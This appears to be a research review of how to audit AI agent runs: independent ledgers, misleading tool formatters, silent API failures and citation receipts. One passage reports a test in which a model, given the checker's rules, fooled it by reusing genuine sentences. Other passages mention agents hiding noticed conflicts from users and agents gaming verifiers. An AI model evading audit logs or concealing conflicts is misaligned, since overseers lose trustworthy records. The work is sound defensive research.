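A better approach is to have a separate program keep its own record and compare it with the harness's. Any harness has to send requests to the model and act on files and programs, so Dai and colleagues placed a separate logging program at those two points. It records the messages between harness and model, the programs that start and the files that change. The harness cannot write to this log, which they call a ledger. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.

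A program splits the trace and the ledger into units, such as one message or one tool output. If T is the set of units in the trace and L the set in the ledger, then

L ∖ T = what the harness left out,
T ∖ L = what the harness added or rewrote.

If the harness passed 12,400 to the model in the Harnby run but recorded 24,800, the true figure would appear in the first set and the false one in the second. The program also needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes for itself.

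The comparison found all 28 of aider's falsifications. The harder tests gave the program one unfamiliar trace at a time, as an auditor would encounter it:

| Traces | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Unaltered traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |
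| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 0 of 56 |

The first row shows that the program caught 109 of 115 alterations in total, with one false alarm. That single false alarm makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the team added some exemptions after reading the unaltered traces. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered traces.

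The second row is the best evidence. The team committed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms. It also reported missing messages in 15 of the 84 unaltered traces, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had really lost. When the team compared 199 traces from the first two rows with the ledger of a run on a different task, the program flagged all of them, so the rules do not pass everything.

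The third row comes with one correction. The scoring script, which the team had chosen in advance, could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. They later decoded the export and found all 8.

Dai and colleagues also tested the program against an attacker who knows its rules. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 traces. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same trace, and all got through, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After the first 50 attempts, the team wrote a stricter version that doesn't count a genuine sentence as evidence for its copy. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered traces from cline.

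The method adds only about a millisecond to each model call. The team's ledger takes up 2.78 times as much space as the trace, though 1.08 times would be enough. The ledger also holds a second copy of everything the model reads, which worsens the privacy problem that leads OpenTelemetry to leave content out by default. Zhao, who wants every deployment to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action, would keep only the fields needed to settle the claim in question. That is enough for a narrow claim about approvals, but an auditor comparing an answer with its evidence needs the full text.

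### What the second record cannot see

If a harness gives the model the same false result that it records in the trace, the messages between harness and model do not expose the deception. Dai and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of failing tests with passing results before either the model or the trace received it. The ledger of messages then contained the false result too, but the second writer had separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure. The exit code exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failing result to replace, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. Exit codes suit tests, which either pass or fail, but they would not expose a doctored search result, because a search that returns false text can still finish normally.

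The text of a run's last tool output also can't be checked. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the ledger has only its exit code. The one rewrite that the program missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was in a last tool output. The program also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes, since there is no independent record of them.

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, who keeps the second record, is honest. An operator who controls the ledger's database could remove its protections and rewrite it. The model's provider can act as a check on the operator if it stores its own copy of each call. For the main GPT-5.5 runs, the team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The provider can't act as an independent check when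 it is also the operator, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigators worked largely from transcripts supplied by OpenAI, and they note that a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

The tests covered coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that sends emails or changes customer accounts would need a second writer to record those actions where they take effect. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log verifies correctly and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The extra email shows that the log may be incomplete, but not who is responsible. The agent may have sent it by a route that nobody logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. To settle this, the gateway would also have to record which program sent each message.

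## Does a tool's output say what the tool did?

A trace can mislead even when an independent record confirms that it is complete and that each observation in it is the text the model received. Each observation is a description of what a tool did, generated by code, and it may leave out something important.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes how this happened in his own system, a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One of its tools lists the documents from a given year but fetches at most 20. The archive has 4,772 documents from 1920, but when asked for that year, the tool fetched 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)" above the list.

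An agent sees neither the database nor the code that sets the limit, so it doesn't know that the tool left out 4,752 documents. If it reports that the archive has 20 documents from 1920, a verifier who compares the answer with the tool's output will approve it. A second record of the run doesn't expose the error, because it contains the same output as the trace.

### Four kinds of omission

A formatter is the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. Jeffries calls a formatter "warped" if the tool worked but the text distorts the result. He found four types of defect in his system's formatters.

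A search tool can report that it searched more text than it did. The tool for searching within a document read only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field, but it printed "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. In seven documents, at least one word appeared only beyond that limit, so a search for that word wrongly found nothing. One such word began at character 1,000,072.

An output with a completeness defect doesn't show that its list has been cut short, as in the search for 1920. The same could happen in searches for 90 different years.

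A tool's output has an uncertainty defect when it presents an estimate as a fact. The tool estimated a match's page number from how far through the text the match appeared. An early draft of the formatter printed this estimate as the exact page, but a code review caught the problem before release.

The last type concerns the origin of identifiers. The system numbered documents and page scans separately, but its output did not show which kind of number it gave. Nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan, so an agent that used a document number to fetch a scan would get a normal response containing the wrong item. In production, an agent cited the wrong item this way.

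None of these defects causes an error, so the error column of a trace would be empty in every case.

### The same result in two wordings

To measure the effect of the wording alone, Jeffries took 40 tool calls with known correct answers, ten for each type of defect, and wrote up each result twice, once in distorted form and once with the missing facts included. For 1920, Jeffries wrote in the clear version that the list showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents and that 4,752 more matched.

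Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question five times with each wording, for a total of 1,200 runs. Jeffries had listed in advance the claims that the database contradicted or the evidence could not support. Two models checked the answers for these claims, and a person decided the 4% of cases where the models disagreed. The agent results below exclude eight cases that he had used to refine the grading.

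| Defect | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim: warped wording | Clear wording | Verifiers' acceptances of a false answer: warped wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 120 of 120 | 9 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 74 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 120 of 120 | 24 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Identifier origin | 120 of 120 | 113 of 120 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

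Clear wording cut the rate of unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for scope, completeness and uncertainty. The completeness rate was lower to begin with because the grading rules allowed statements such as "the search found 20 documents", which is true of the search. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer like this about 1920, and a user who read it would not learn about the other 4,752 documents. The table therefore probably understates how often the warped wording would mislead people.

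However, in one scope case the clear wording changed an instruction as well as adding facts. The warped text allowed the agent to tell the user that a word was absent from the transcript, and the clear text told it not to. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents following instructions, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the added facts.

Clear wording barely helped with identifiers. In these cases the user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number and a link to the archive. The right answer was that the output gave no scan number, but only 7 of the 120 answers written from the clear wording said so. In the example Jeffries published, the clear version only changed "1064" to "doc:1064". The wording might have worked better if it had stated that no scan number was available. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the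 difference between the two kinds of number. This seems safer, since a tool that rejects document numbers in place of scan numbers doesn't depend on how carefully a model reads a label.

### Supported or correct

For the verifier columns in the table, Jeffries wrote one false answer per case, such as that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool output supported it. For the scope, completeness and uncertainty defects, they accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the warped wording and rejected them 90 times out of 90 with the clear wording. For the same defects, verifiers also accepted 92% to 95% of the unsupported answers that agents had themselves written from warped outputs.

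A further test shows what the verifiers lacked. Jeffries took 46 of the agents' false answers about scope and completeness and had two models judge each one. He varied both the question and the evidence:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

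Asking the verifiers whether the answers were correct made no difference by itself, because nothing in the output contradicted the answers. Adding the missing facts helped only partly, since a verifier asked whether an output supports an answer may reasonably ignore facts from elsewhere. The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked about correctness.

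A claim can be supported by a tool's output and still be false. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately avoid judging whether the statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to other measures. "According to the tool, the archive has 20 documents from 1920" can pass this test even if the archive has a different number. The definition of support by Wang and colleagues also takes the observation as true, so an auditor who finds support for every claim in an answer has not yet checked whether the tools were right.

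Jeffries built his cases around defects he already knew about, so his rates come from a stress test and don't show how common such defects are. Each agent also saw only one output and, unlike a deployed agent, could not make further calls. But warped formatters exist elsewhere too. Jeffries wrote a prompt for a coding agent to compare the text each formatter produces with what the code does, tried it on two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found a defect in each. An OpenClaw tool reported messages as not found if they were outside the recent history it had searched, and the project has since accepted his fix.

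### Failures before the text is written

Information can also go missing before it reaches the formatter. Many tools get their data through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Code called a wrapper often adapts the API for agents. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call seemed to succeed but returned an incomplete or unclear result, with no notice of the problem. They traced 52 of these failures to the API and 25 to the wrapper.

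One of the wrappers is for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants and their links to disease. ClinVar's API marks which laboratory submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops the mark, so an agent can't tell which ones contribute. Singh and colleagues selected tools with documented signs of possible failures, and they caution against treating their figures as typical rates.

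An API may also mishandle a request without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a commercial people-search service two requests that differed only in the name of a job level. The service returned 28,417 people for "vp" and none for "vice_president", with a success status code both times. An agent that used "vice_president" could report that no such people existed and cite the search result as evidence.

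How an API publishes its rules made a large difference. When a program could check the rule, for example against a fixed list of accepted values, all 111 malformed requests that the server could not interpret produced an error. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. In 41% of the 94 agent runs that ended with an empty result, the agent told the user that nothing existed. It tried a different value in 12% and never recovered the missing data. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the APIs, though they also found many prose-only rules in a separate public collection of API documents.

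Agents are much better at noticing failures that come with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault. Adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise reports that agents are honest about a failed tool when the tool's response explicitly indicates the failure.

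A harness can sometimes expose a silent failure by sending extra queries. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use the fact that, for two conditions A and B, the counts N from a working API should satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a catalogue holds 150 human tissue samples, of which 60 are frozen. A working API returns 60 for frozen samples, 90 for samples that are not frozen, and 150 for all samples, so the first two counts add up to the third. If the API ignores the condition "frozen", it returns 150 for all three queries, and the counts no longer add up. An ordinary trace contains only the query for frozen samples, so an auditor who reads it later sees a plausible count and has nothing to compare it with.

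Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research APIs and found that 11 failed silently in at least one way. They then built a test catalogue with deliberate faults. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4%. Warnings did little to change this in the open models. When a judge model saw the extra queries and flagged a count as suspect, the agents still reported it in 77.4% of cases. When the harness withheld counts that failed the check, wrong answers from these models fell to 1.7%, but the agents then mostly replied that they could not determine the count. The check also misses faults that leave the sum of the counts for B and "not B" correct. For example, an API that matches only the beginning of a word may count too many records under B and correspondingly too few under "not B".

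### When the output is false

In the cases so far, the tool or its wrapper dropped information. A search can also return a page that is wrong. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent does worse with misleading search results than with none. They kept the prompt, available actions and agent loop the same, and changed only what the search tool returned.

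HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several pages. Answers were scored out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. In a small test with a calculator, scores were also highest with correct results and lowest with wrong ones.

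Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with passages from pages on related topics, which were less obviously wrong, than with no results, scoring 9.5. But its score recovered to 39.1 when only the first result was misleading and later searches worked. Persistent bad results therefore seem much more harmful than a single one. All the models in the study are fairly old, and most are small.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models, including more recent ones. They altered the answers in web-search results, the claims in summaries written by a second agent, and the numbers returned by a code-running tool. A question about the German chancellor, for instance, might come back with results that named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. Agents sometimes ignore what they retrieve, but these often repeated it:

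| Tool | Agent adopted the false content | Same, on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because these agents gave up answers that the same models could produce unaided. An agent that searches for something it doesn't know has little choice but to trust the result. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false answers.

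When agents adopted false content from search or code execution, they warned the user in only 4.2% of answers, even though some had noted the conflict, or even the correct value, in their reasoning text. *MemToC* (2026) had a similar result with five smaller models, as none of 120 annotated responses acknowledged that the tool had contradicted the model's own answer. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further calls, adoption of false content fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code execution but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

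One question asked which animal was the first to orbit the Earth. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika, but several answered Albert II after reading altered search results that named him. The trace of such a run can be complete and accurate even though the answer is false. The search result supports the answer, and the answer depends causally on it, since the same model named Laika when it had no tool.

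## How can an agent show which observation supports each claim?

Closing the provenance gap requires linking each sentence of the answer to the observations that support it. A second program can add these links after the answer is finished, or the agent can add them as it writes.

### Citing afterwards or while writing

A program can add citations after an answer is written by searching the sources for the passage that best matches each sentence. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that identifies the source from the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. These methods work with models that weren't trained to cite, but the second pass takes extra computation. Citing while writing needs only one pass, but it depends on the model following the required format.

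Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, using four datasets and the same small model for nearly all the methods. Citing afterwards usually covered more of the correct sources. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the most advanced method that cited afterwards had 75% coverage and 42% citation correctness, against 37% and 21% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing while writing had higher correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower coverage (27% against 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

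The FEVER result is hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they define recall and coverage in almost the same way. But a recall of 27% would limit correctness to about 43%, so the 94% correctness must depend on a difference between recall and coverage that they don't explain. The methods they compared also differ in more than the timing of the citations.

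A citation next to a sentence often fails to support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the setting. Some of the other claims had support in another cited page or an uncited search result.

An agent can cite entries in its own trace. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a research agent wraps each claim in a tag that identifies the page visit supporting it. Its instructions forbid citing failed visits, invented identifiers or search listings. In *PathAnchor* (2026), a program checks a scientific agent's citations against the records the agent opened during the run. The program checks that the agent opened each cited source, but not that the source supports the claim.

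### Naming the kind of support

A reader can check a citation more easily if the agent states how the source supports the sentence. The reader can check a direct quotation by comparing the words, but has to follow the reasoning to check a conclusion drawn from two sources.

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a task for language models. Given a finished text and its source documents, a model has to find the source sentences that each sentence in the text draws on and label the relation as quotation, compression (a summary or paraphrase), inference or "others", which includes negation.

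People find the labels difficult too. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on relation types ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, depending on the language and the number of documents, and agreement on which source sentences to choose ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. With a search step to help it find candidate sentences, GPT-4o labelled 299 of 672 true inferences correctly and mislabelled 311 as compression.

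Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on expert-checked answers to produce these links as it writes. After each sentence, the model lists one or more triples, each containing a document number, a sentence number and a relation. They used Zhu and colleagues' relations except "others". A triple counted as correct only if all three parts matched the reference. The model's F1 was 51.21%, compared with 44.55% for the best of 14 models without this training.

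Quotation was again the easiest relation. A judge model gave GenProve 4.43 out of 5 for quotations, 2.45 for compressions and 1.40 for inferences. The labels are therefore least reliable for inferences, where readers most need help.

Wei and colleagues also found that good provenance records can come with worse answers. When they removed the part of the training reward based on the answer's similarity to the reference answer, the F1 of the triples rose to 60.32%, but the judge's overall score fell from 3.14 to 2.71.

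### The record that TRACER adds

Both of these projects deal with fixed collections of text. An agent gathers its sources as it works, and they may include pictures, search results and calculations. TRACER, the method by which Yu and colleagues trained the agent in the motorcycle case, extends typed provenance to this setting. For each sentence sᵢ of its answer, the agent writes a set of triples

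Pᵢ = {(ℓᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ, rᵢⱼ)},

where ℓ identifies a tool call (which Yu and colleagues call a tool turn), z is the piece of its output that the agent cites, called the evidence span, and r is the relation between that evidence and the sentence. They define the relations as follows:

| Relation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The sentence repeats what the observation states, with little change | OCR returns "Yamaha", and the sentence reports that the visible text reads "Yamaha" |
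| Compression | The sentence shortens a longer observation without adding any reasoning | An image description lists many details, and the sentence reports that the picture shows a Yamaha-branded motorcycle |
| Inference | The sentence combines, compares or calculates from observations | The picture identifies a manufacturer, a search gives the date of its first race, and the sentence states when that manufacturer entered racing |

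A sentence can have several triples. In the Harnby run, the sentence "Harnby has about 400 residents per square kilometre" could have these three:

| Tool call | Evidence span | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1, search | "12,400 residents" | Inference |
| Call 3, search | "31 square kilometres" | Inference |
| Call 4, calculator | "400" | Quotation |

A verifier first checks the format of the whole record, including whether every sentence has at least one triple. It then makes three checks on each triple, and each check gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure:

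- **Turn.** The cited call exists. A triple that cites call 7 of the Harnby run fails.
- **Source.** The cited text really comes from that call's output. A triple that quotes "24,800 residents" from call 1 fails.
- **Relation.** The evidence supports the sentence in the way the label indicates. A triple that cites the town's area as evidence for its population fails.

The validity of the triple is the product of the three results:

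v = v_turn × v_src × v_rel.

A triple is therefore invalid if it fails any of the three checks. An ordinary program could do the turn check, and the source check when the output is text, but the relation check needs judgement. In the evaluation, Yu and colleagues use a language model for all three.

Their published prompts use two different numbering schemes for the calls. In the prompt for writing reference records, a call's number is its position in the run, so a run's only Google search is GoogleSearch_3 if two other calls came before it. In the verifier's prompt, the number is how many times the agent has called that particular tool, which would make the same search GoogleSearch_1, so a verifier that followed its prompt literally would reject a correct record.

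### How records become rewards

Yu and colleagues train the agent in two stages. It first imitates example runs that include provenance records. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts each question eight times, and training makes the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Three rewards determine the score. The answer reward R_vqa is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The citation-efficiency reward is the share of tool calls that at least one valid triple cites:

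R_cite = |T_cited| / max(|T_called|, 1).

The traceability reward multiplies the result of the format check, C_schema, by the validity of every triple in the answer:

R_trace = C_schema × ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ vᵢⱼ.

The total is

R_total = R_vqa × R_trace × (w₀ + w_cite × R_cite),

with w₀ = 1 and w_cite = 0.5.

In the Harnby run, the agent made four calls and the record cites three of them, because the page that timed out provided no evidence. R_cite is therefore 3/4 = 0.75. If the answer is correct and all the triples are valid, the total is 1 × 1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 1.375.

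Suppose the agent adds that the town's population is growing. No observation supports this, so any triple it writes for the sentence should fail the relation check. R_trace is then zero, which makes the whole reward zero even though the population density is correct. The agent can't avoid this by leaving out the triple, because the format check requires one for every sentence.

The total would have been 1.5 without the call that timed out, so the agent loses reward for a call that had a purpose but failed by chance. An agent may also need calls that it never cites, such as a search that rules out a wrong lead. Discouraging such calls probably does little harm on short questions about pictures, but it could make an agent less thorough in long research.

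So far, every call in a run shares the same reward. To distinguish between them, Yu and colleagues give each call t its own credit:

c_t = R_vqa × R_trace × min(1, n_t),

where n_t is the number of valid triples that cite the call. The credit is 1 for a cited call in a correct and fully traceable run, and 0 otherwise. The training program multiplies it by 0.3 and adds it to the score of the tokens with which the model wrote that call. In the Harnby example without the remark about growth, the tokens of the three cited calls score 1.375 + 0.3 = 1.675, and all the others score 1.375. The program then compares these scores with those from the other seven attempts. The call that timed out still benefits from the run's success, but less than the others.

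A call in a failed run earns no credit, even if it found something useful. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters in long searches. In its data, 7.0% of the steps in incorrect runs found evidence needed to answer the question, while 83.5% of the steps in correct runs found none.

STAMP starts from the documents that the final answer cites and has a model judge which of them support a required fact. It then gives credit for each supporting document d to the earliest step that made it available:

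step(d) = min {t : d ∈ A_t},

where A_t is the set of documents that first appeared at step t. Credited steps get a larger boost in a run that scored above average and a smaller penalty in one that scored below. On three search benchmarks, this raised accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9%, from 30.8% to 36.3% and from 70.0% to 73.0%. Crediting every step that came across a supporting document worked less well.

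STAMP needs a list of the required facts for each training question. Xu and colleagues had these lists because they built the questions themselves. TRACER needs only the correct answer and a verifier. Both methods give credit for finding or citing good evidence, but neither tests whether the evidence changed the answer.

### Where the reference records come from

To train and test TRACER, Yu and colleagues built TRACE-BENCH from ToolVQA, a collection of questions about pictures. ToolVQA includes tool calls, their outputs and correct answers, but does not link claims to outputs. Yu and colleagues gave a model each stored run with the correct answer and asked it to write an explanation with a triple for every sentence.

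TRACER presents provenance as part of writing the answer, but its agents learn from records that a model wrote by working backwards from an answer it already had. These records can show which observations support the answer, though they are much weaker evidence of how it was reached.

Three filters then removed faulty records, leaving 14,183 of the 23,655 candidates. The first discarded records in the wrong format and explanations that contradicted the correct answer. The last used a model to check that each cited call and piece of evidence was real and that the relation made sense.

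Between these two steps, Yu and colleagues tested whether the cited evidence made a difference. They removed or masked each piece of it, left the rest of the run unchanged, and had a verifier assess the answer and its record again. If nothing changed, they discarded the record, because the evidence might have been redundant or the model might have already known the answer. They treat a change as a useful signal for filtering, not as proof that the evidence was necessary.

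This filter can also discard well-supported answers. If two searches independently give the same population for Harnby, removing either one doesn't change the answer, although a careful reader would trust it more with both. TRACE-BENCH may therefore contain too few claims with several independent sources. Its sentences average only 1.07 triples, although short answers to simple questions could also explain the low average. Quotations make up 66.5% of the triples, inferences 22.9% and compressions 10.5%, so the benchmark mostly tests quotation, the easiest relation.

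### What the training achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the agents on 2,550 questions. Traceability accuracy is the share of answers whose records pass all the checks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the verifier. Provenance F1 measures how well the triples match the reference records.

| System | Answer accuracy | Tool calls | Traceability accuracy | Provenance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 54.43% | 1,569 | – | – |
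| Qwen3-VL-8B with tools | 26.62% | 5,580 | – | – |
| Same model, trained on tool use only | 70.94% | 4,949 | – | – |
| TRACER, imitation stage only | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% | 70.70% |
| TRACER, both stages | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% | 90.52% |
| Both stages, without R_cite | 75.13% | 4,251 | 87.28% | 79.28% |
| Both stages, without R_trace | 74.58% | 3,839 | 91.67% | 82.77% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from ordinary training on tool use, which added 44 percentage points to the untrained model's score. Learning to write provenance records added 2.6 more points, and reinforcement learning another 4.7. The agent trained with the full method made 30% fewer tool calls than the one trained on tool use alone (3,486 versus 4,949).

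When the agent answered from a run it was given, without making its own tool calls, it was right 95.72% of the time. Most of its remaining mistakes therefore probably arise while it gathers evidence.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to provenance, and their ablations partly support this, since removing either reward on its own lowered accuracy by three to four points. But they didn't test reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general.

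In the ablations, removing the traceability reward surprisingly lowered traceability accuracy by only 1.9 points, while removing the citation-efficiency reward lowered it by 6.3. This is probably because R_cite counts a call only if a valid triple cites it, so it also rewards valid records. The strict rule that one bad triple cancels the whole reward may therefore matter less than its place in the design suggests. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

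TRACER beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 23.8 points, but the comparison doesn't show much because Gemini had no training on these questions. Gemini and the other closed models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. Yu and colleagues trained only one size of model, with 8 billion parameters and seven tools, and they don't know whether larger models would benefit as much.

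Models wrote and filtered the reference records behind the provenance scores and also judged traceability, so these models may share blind spots. An agent trained on a verifier's verdicts can also learn to pass the verifier's checks instead of citing well. Even a perfect score would show only that the cited observations support the claims, not that the claims causally depended on them, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

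### Real quotations that support too little

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models can support their claims without special training. The study gave fourteen models 222 medical questions with relevant sections of clinical guidelines, and asked them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the section the model had cited. A judge model then decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim.

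| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Same, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the models could copy text accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week. In TRACER's terms, this citation would pass the turn and source checks but should fail the relation check. A user who saw a genuine quotation beside the claim could easily assume it covered the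 timing too.

Longer sentences were harder to support fully, and the larger Claude models wrote more of them. But these models also scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length, so length explains only part of the gap. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them that quotations must support every point of a claim, but the gap remained.

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed closely with two of the study's authors, who labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. It was also one of the fourteen models in the study, but checks with two other judges found no sign that it favoured its own answers.

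For the last column, when a claim's quotations left out a detail, the judge searched for the missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had received. This more than doubled the share of fully supported claims for Claude Opus 5, so the model had received most of the evidence but failed to quote it. Combining the two ways of citing therefore seems sensible. The agent would record its sources as it writes, and a second pass would fill the gaps. The record should mark which citations the second pass added, because the agent never named those passages as its sources.

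## How can a claim be bound to the run that produced it?

A genuine citation can end up on the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks a second agent how many people live in Harnby. Its only search fails, and it answers from memory that the town has 12,400 residents. Someone then copies the citation from the original Harnby run onto this answer. An auditor who checks the citation will find a search result that gives the figure, and one who checks the second run's log will find it complete, even though the second agent never saw that search result.

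Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use the term "transplant" for moving a citation from one run to another. A citation can also move between two claims in one answer, or from one version of a document to another. TRACER's triples identify a call and a piece of its output, but nothing in them would reveal a move between runs. Hu and colleagues propose a receipt, a stored record that links a claim to its exact source passage and to the run that produced the claim.

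Software can also lose the link by accident. In one simulated bank task, an agent read a bill, paid the recipient named on it and cited "in-3" as its basis. That label means nothing without a table showing that in-3 was the bill. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) withheld such tables and asked language models which record the agent had cited. In the 28 cases that needed the table, the right response was that the source could not be determined, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unsupported claim about it in 26. It guessed correctly in 22 of those, but an investigator could not have told them from the four wrong ones. With the table, the model gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that looked up the labels made no mistakes with or without the table, so it seems best to keep the table and leave the lookup to a program.

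### How to build a receipt

Suppose the agent in the original run had answered, "Harnby has 12,400 residents and covers 31 square kilometres." To build a receipt for the first half of that sentence, the harness starts by recording where the claim appears. If each of the four calls counts as one event, numbered from zero, then the answer is event 4. The claim starts at character 0 and ends just before character 27. The harness stores this position together with a hash of the claim:

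ρ = (j, f, u, v, h_c),

where j is the event's number, f is the field that contains the text, u and v are the start and end positions, and h_c is the hash.

The harness also records which document and passage the claim rests on, the words "12,400 residents" and their position, and a hash of the passage. A separate list, the manifest, identifies the run and the version of each source, and records whether the agent had permission to read it.

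The harness then writes out every event up to and including the answer, in order, and hashes the whole text to get D_exec. It has to use one fixed format, because even an extra space would change the hash. Finally, it combines all the parts into a single hash. Leaving out a fixed label at the front, the formula is

D_joint = H(D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ ρ ‖ H_R ‖ H_m),

where H_R is a hash of the evidence references and H_m a hash of the manifest. The second agent's run has different events and therefore a different D_exec, so a receipt copied from the original run no longer matches.

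### What the verifier recomputes

Hu and colleagues divide the guarantee into seven properties, each with its own check:

| Property | Check | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim emission | Cut characters 0 to 27 out of event 4 and compare them with the claim and its hash | A claim that someone replaced or moved |
| Source | Reread the passage at the stored position and compare the quotation and hash | A changed or wrong passage |
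| Order of execution | Hash the events again | An added, missing or reordered event |
| Version and access | Compare the source's version and the agent's permission with the manifest | An outdated or forbidden source |
| Replay of the stored run | Reload the saved files in a fresh process and repeat the checks | Files that changed in storage |
| Rerun | Run the agent again and compare the hash of the new events | A change in the model, tools or environment |
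| Separation from the answer key | Confirm that the correct answers stayed out of the run until its record was final | A test in which the agent could see the answers |

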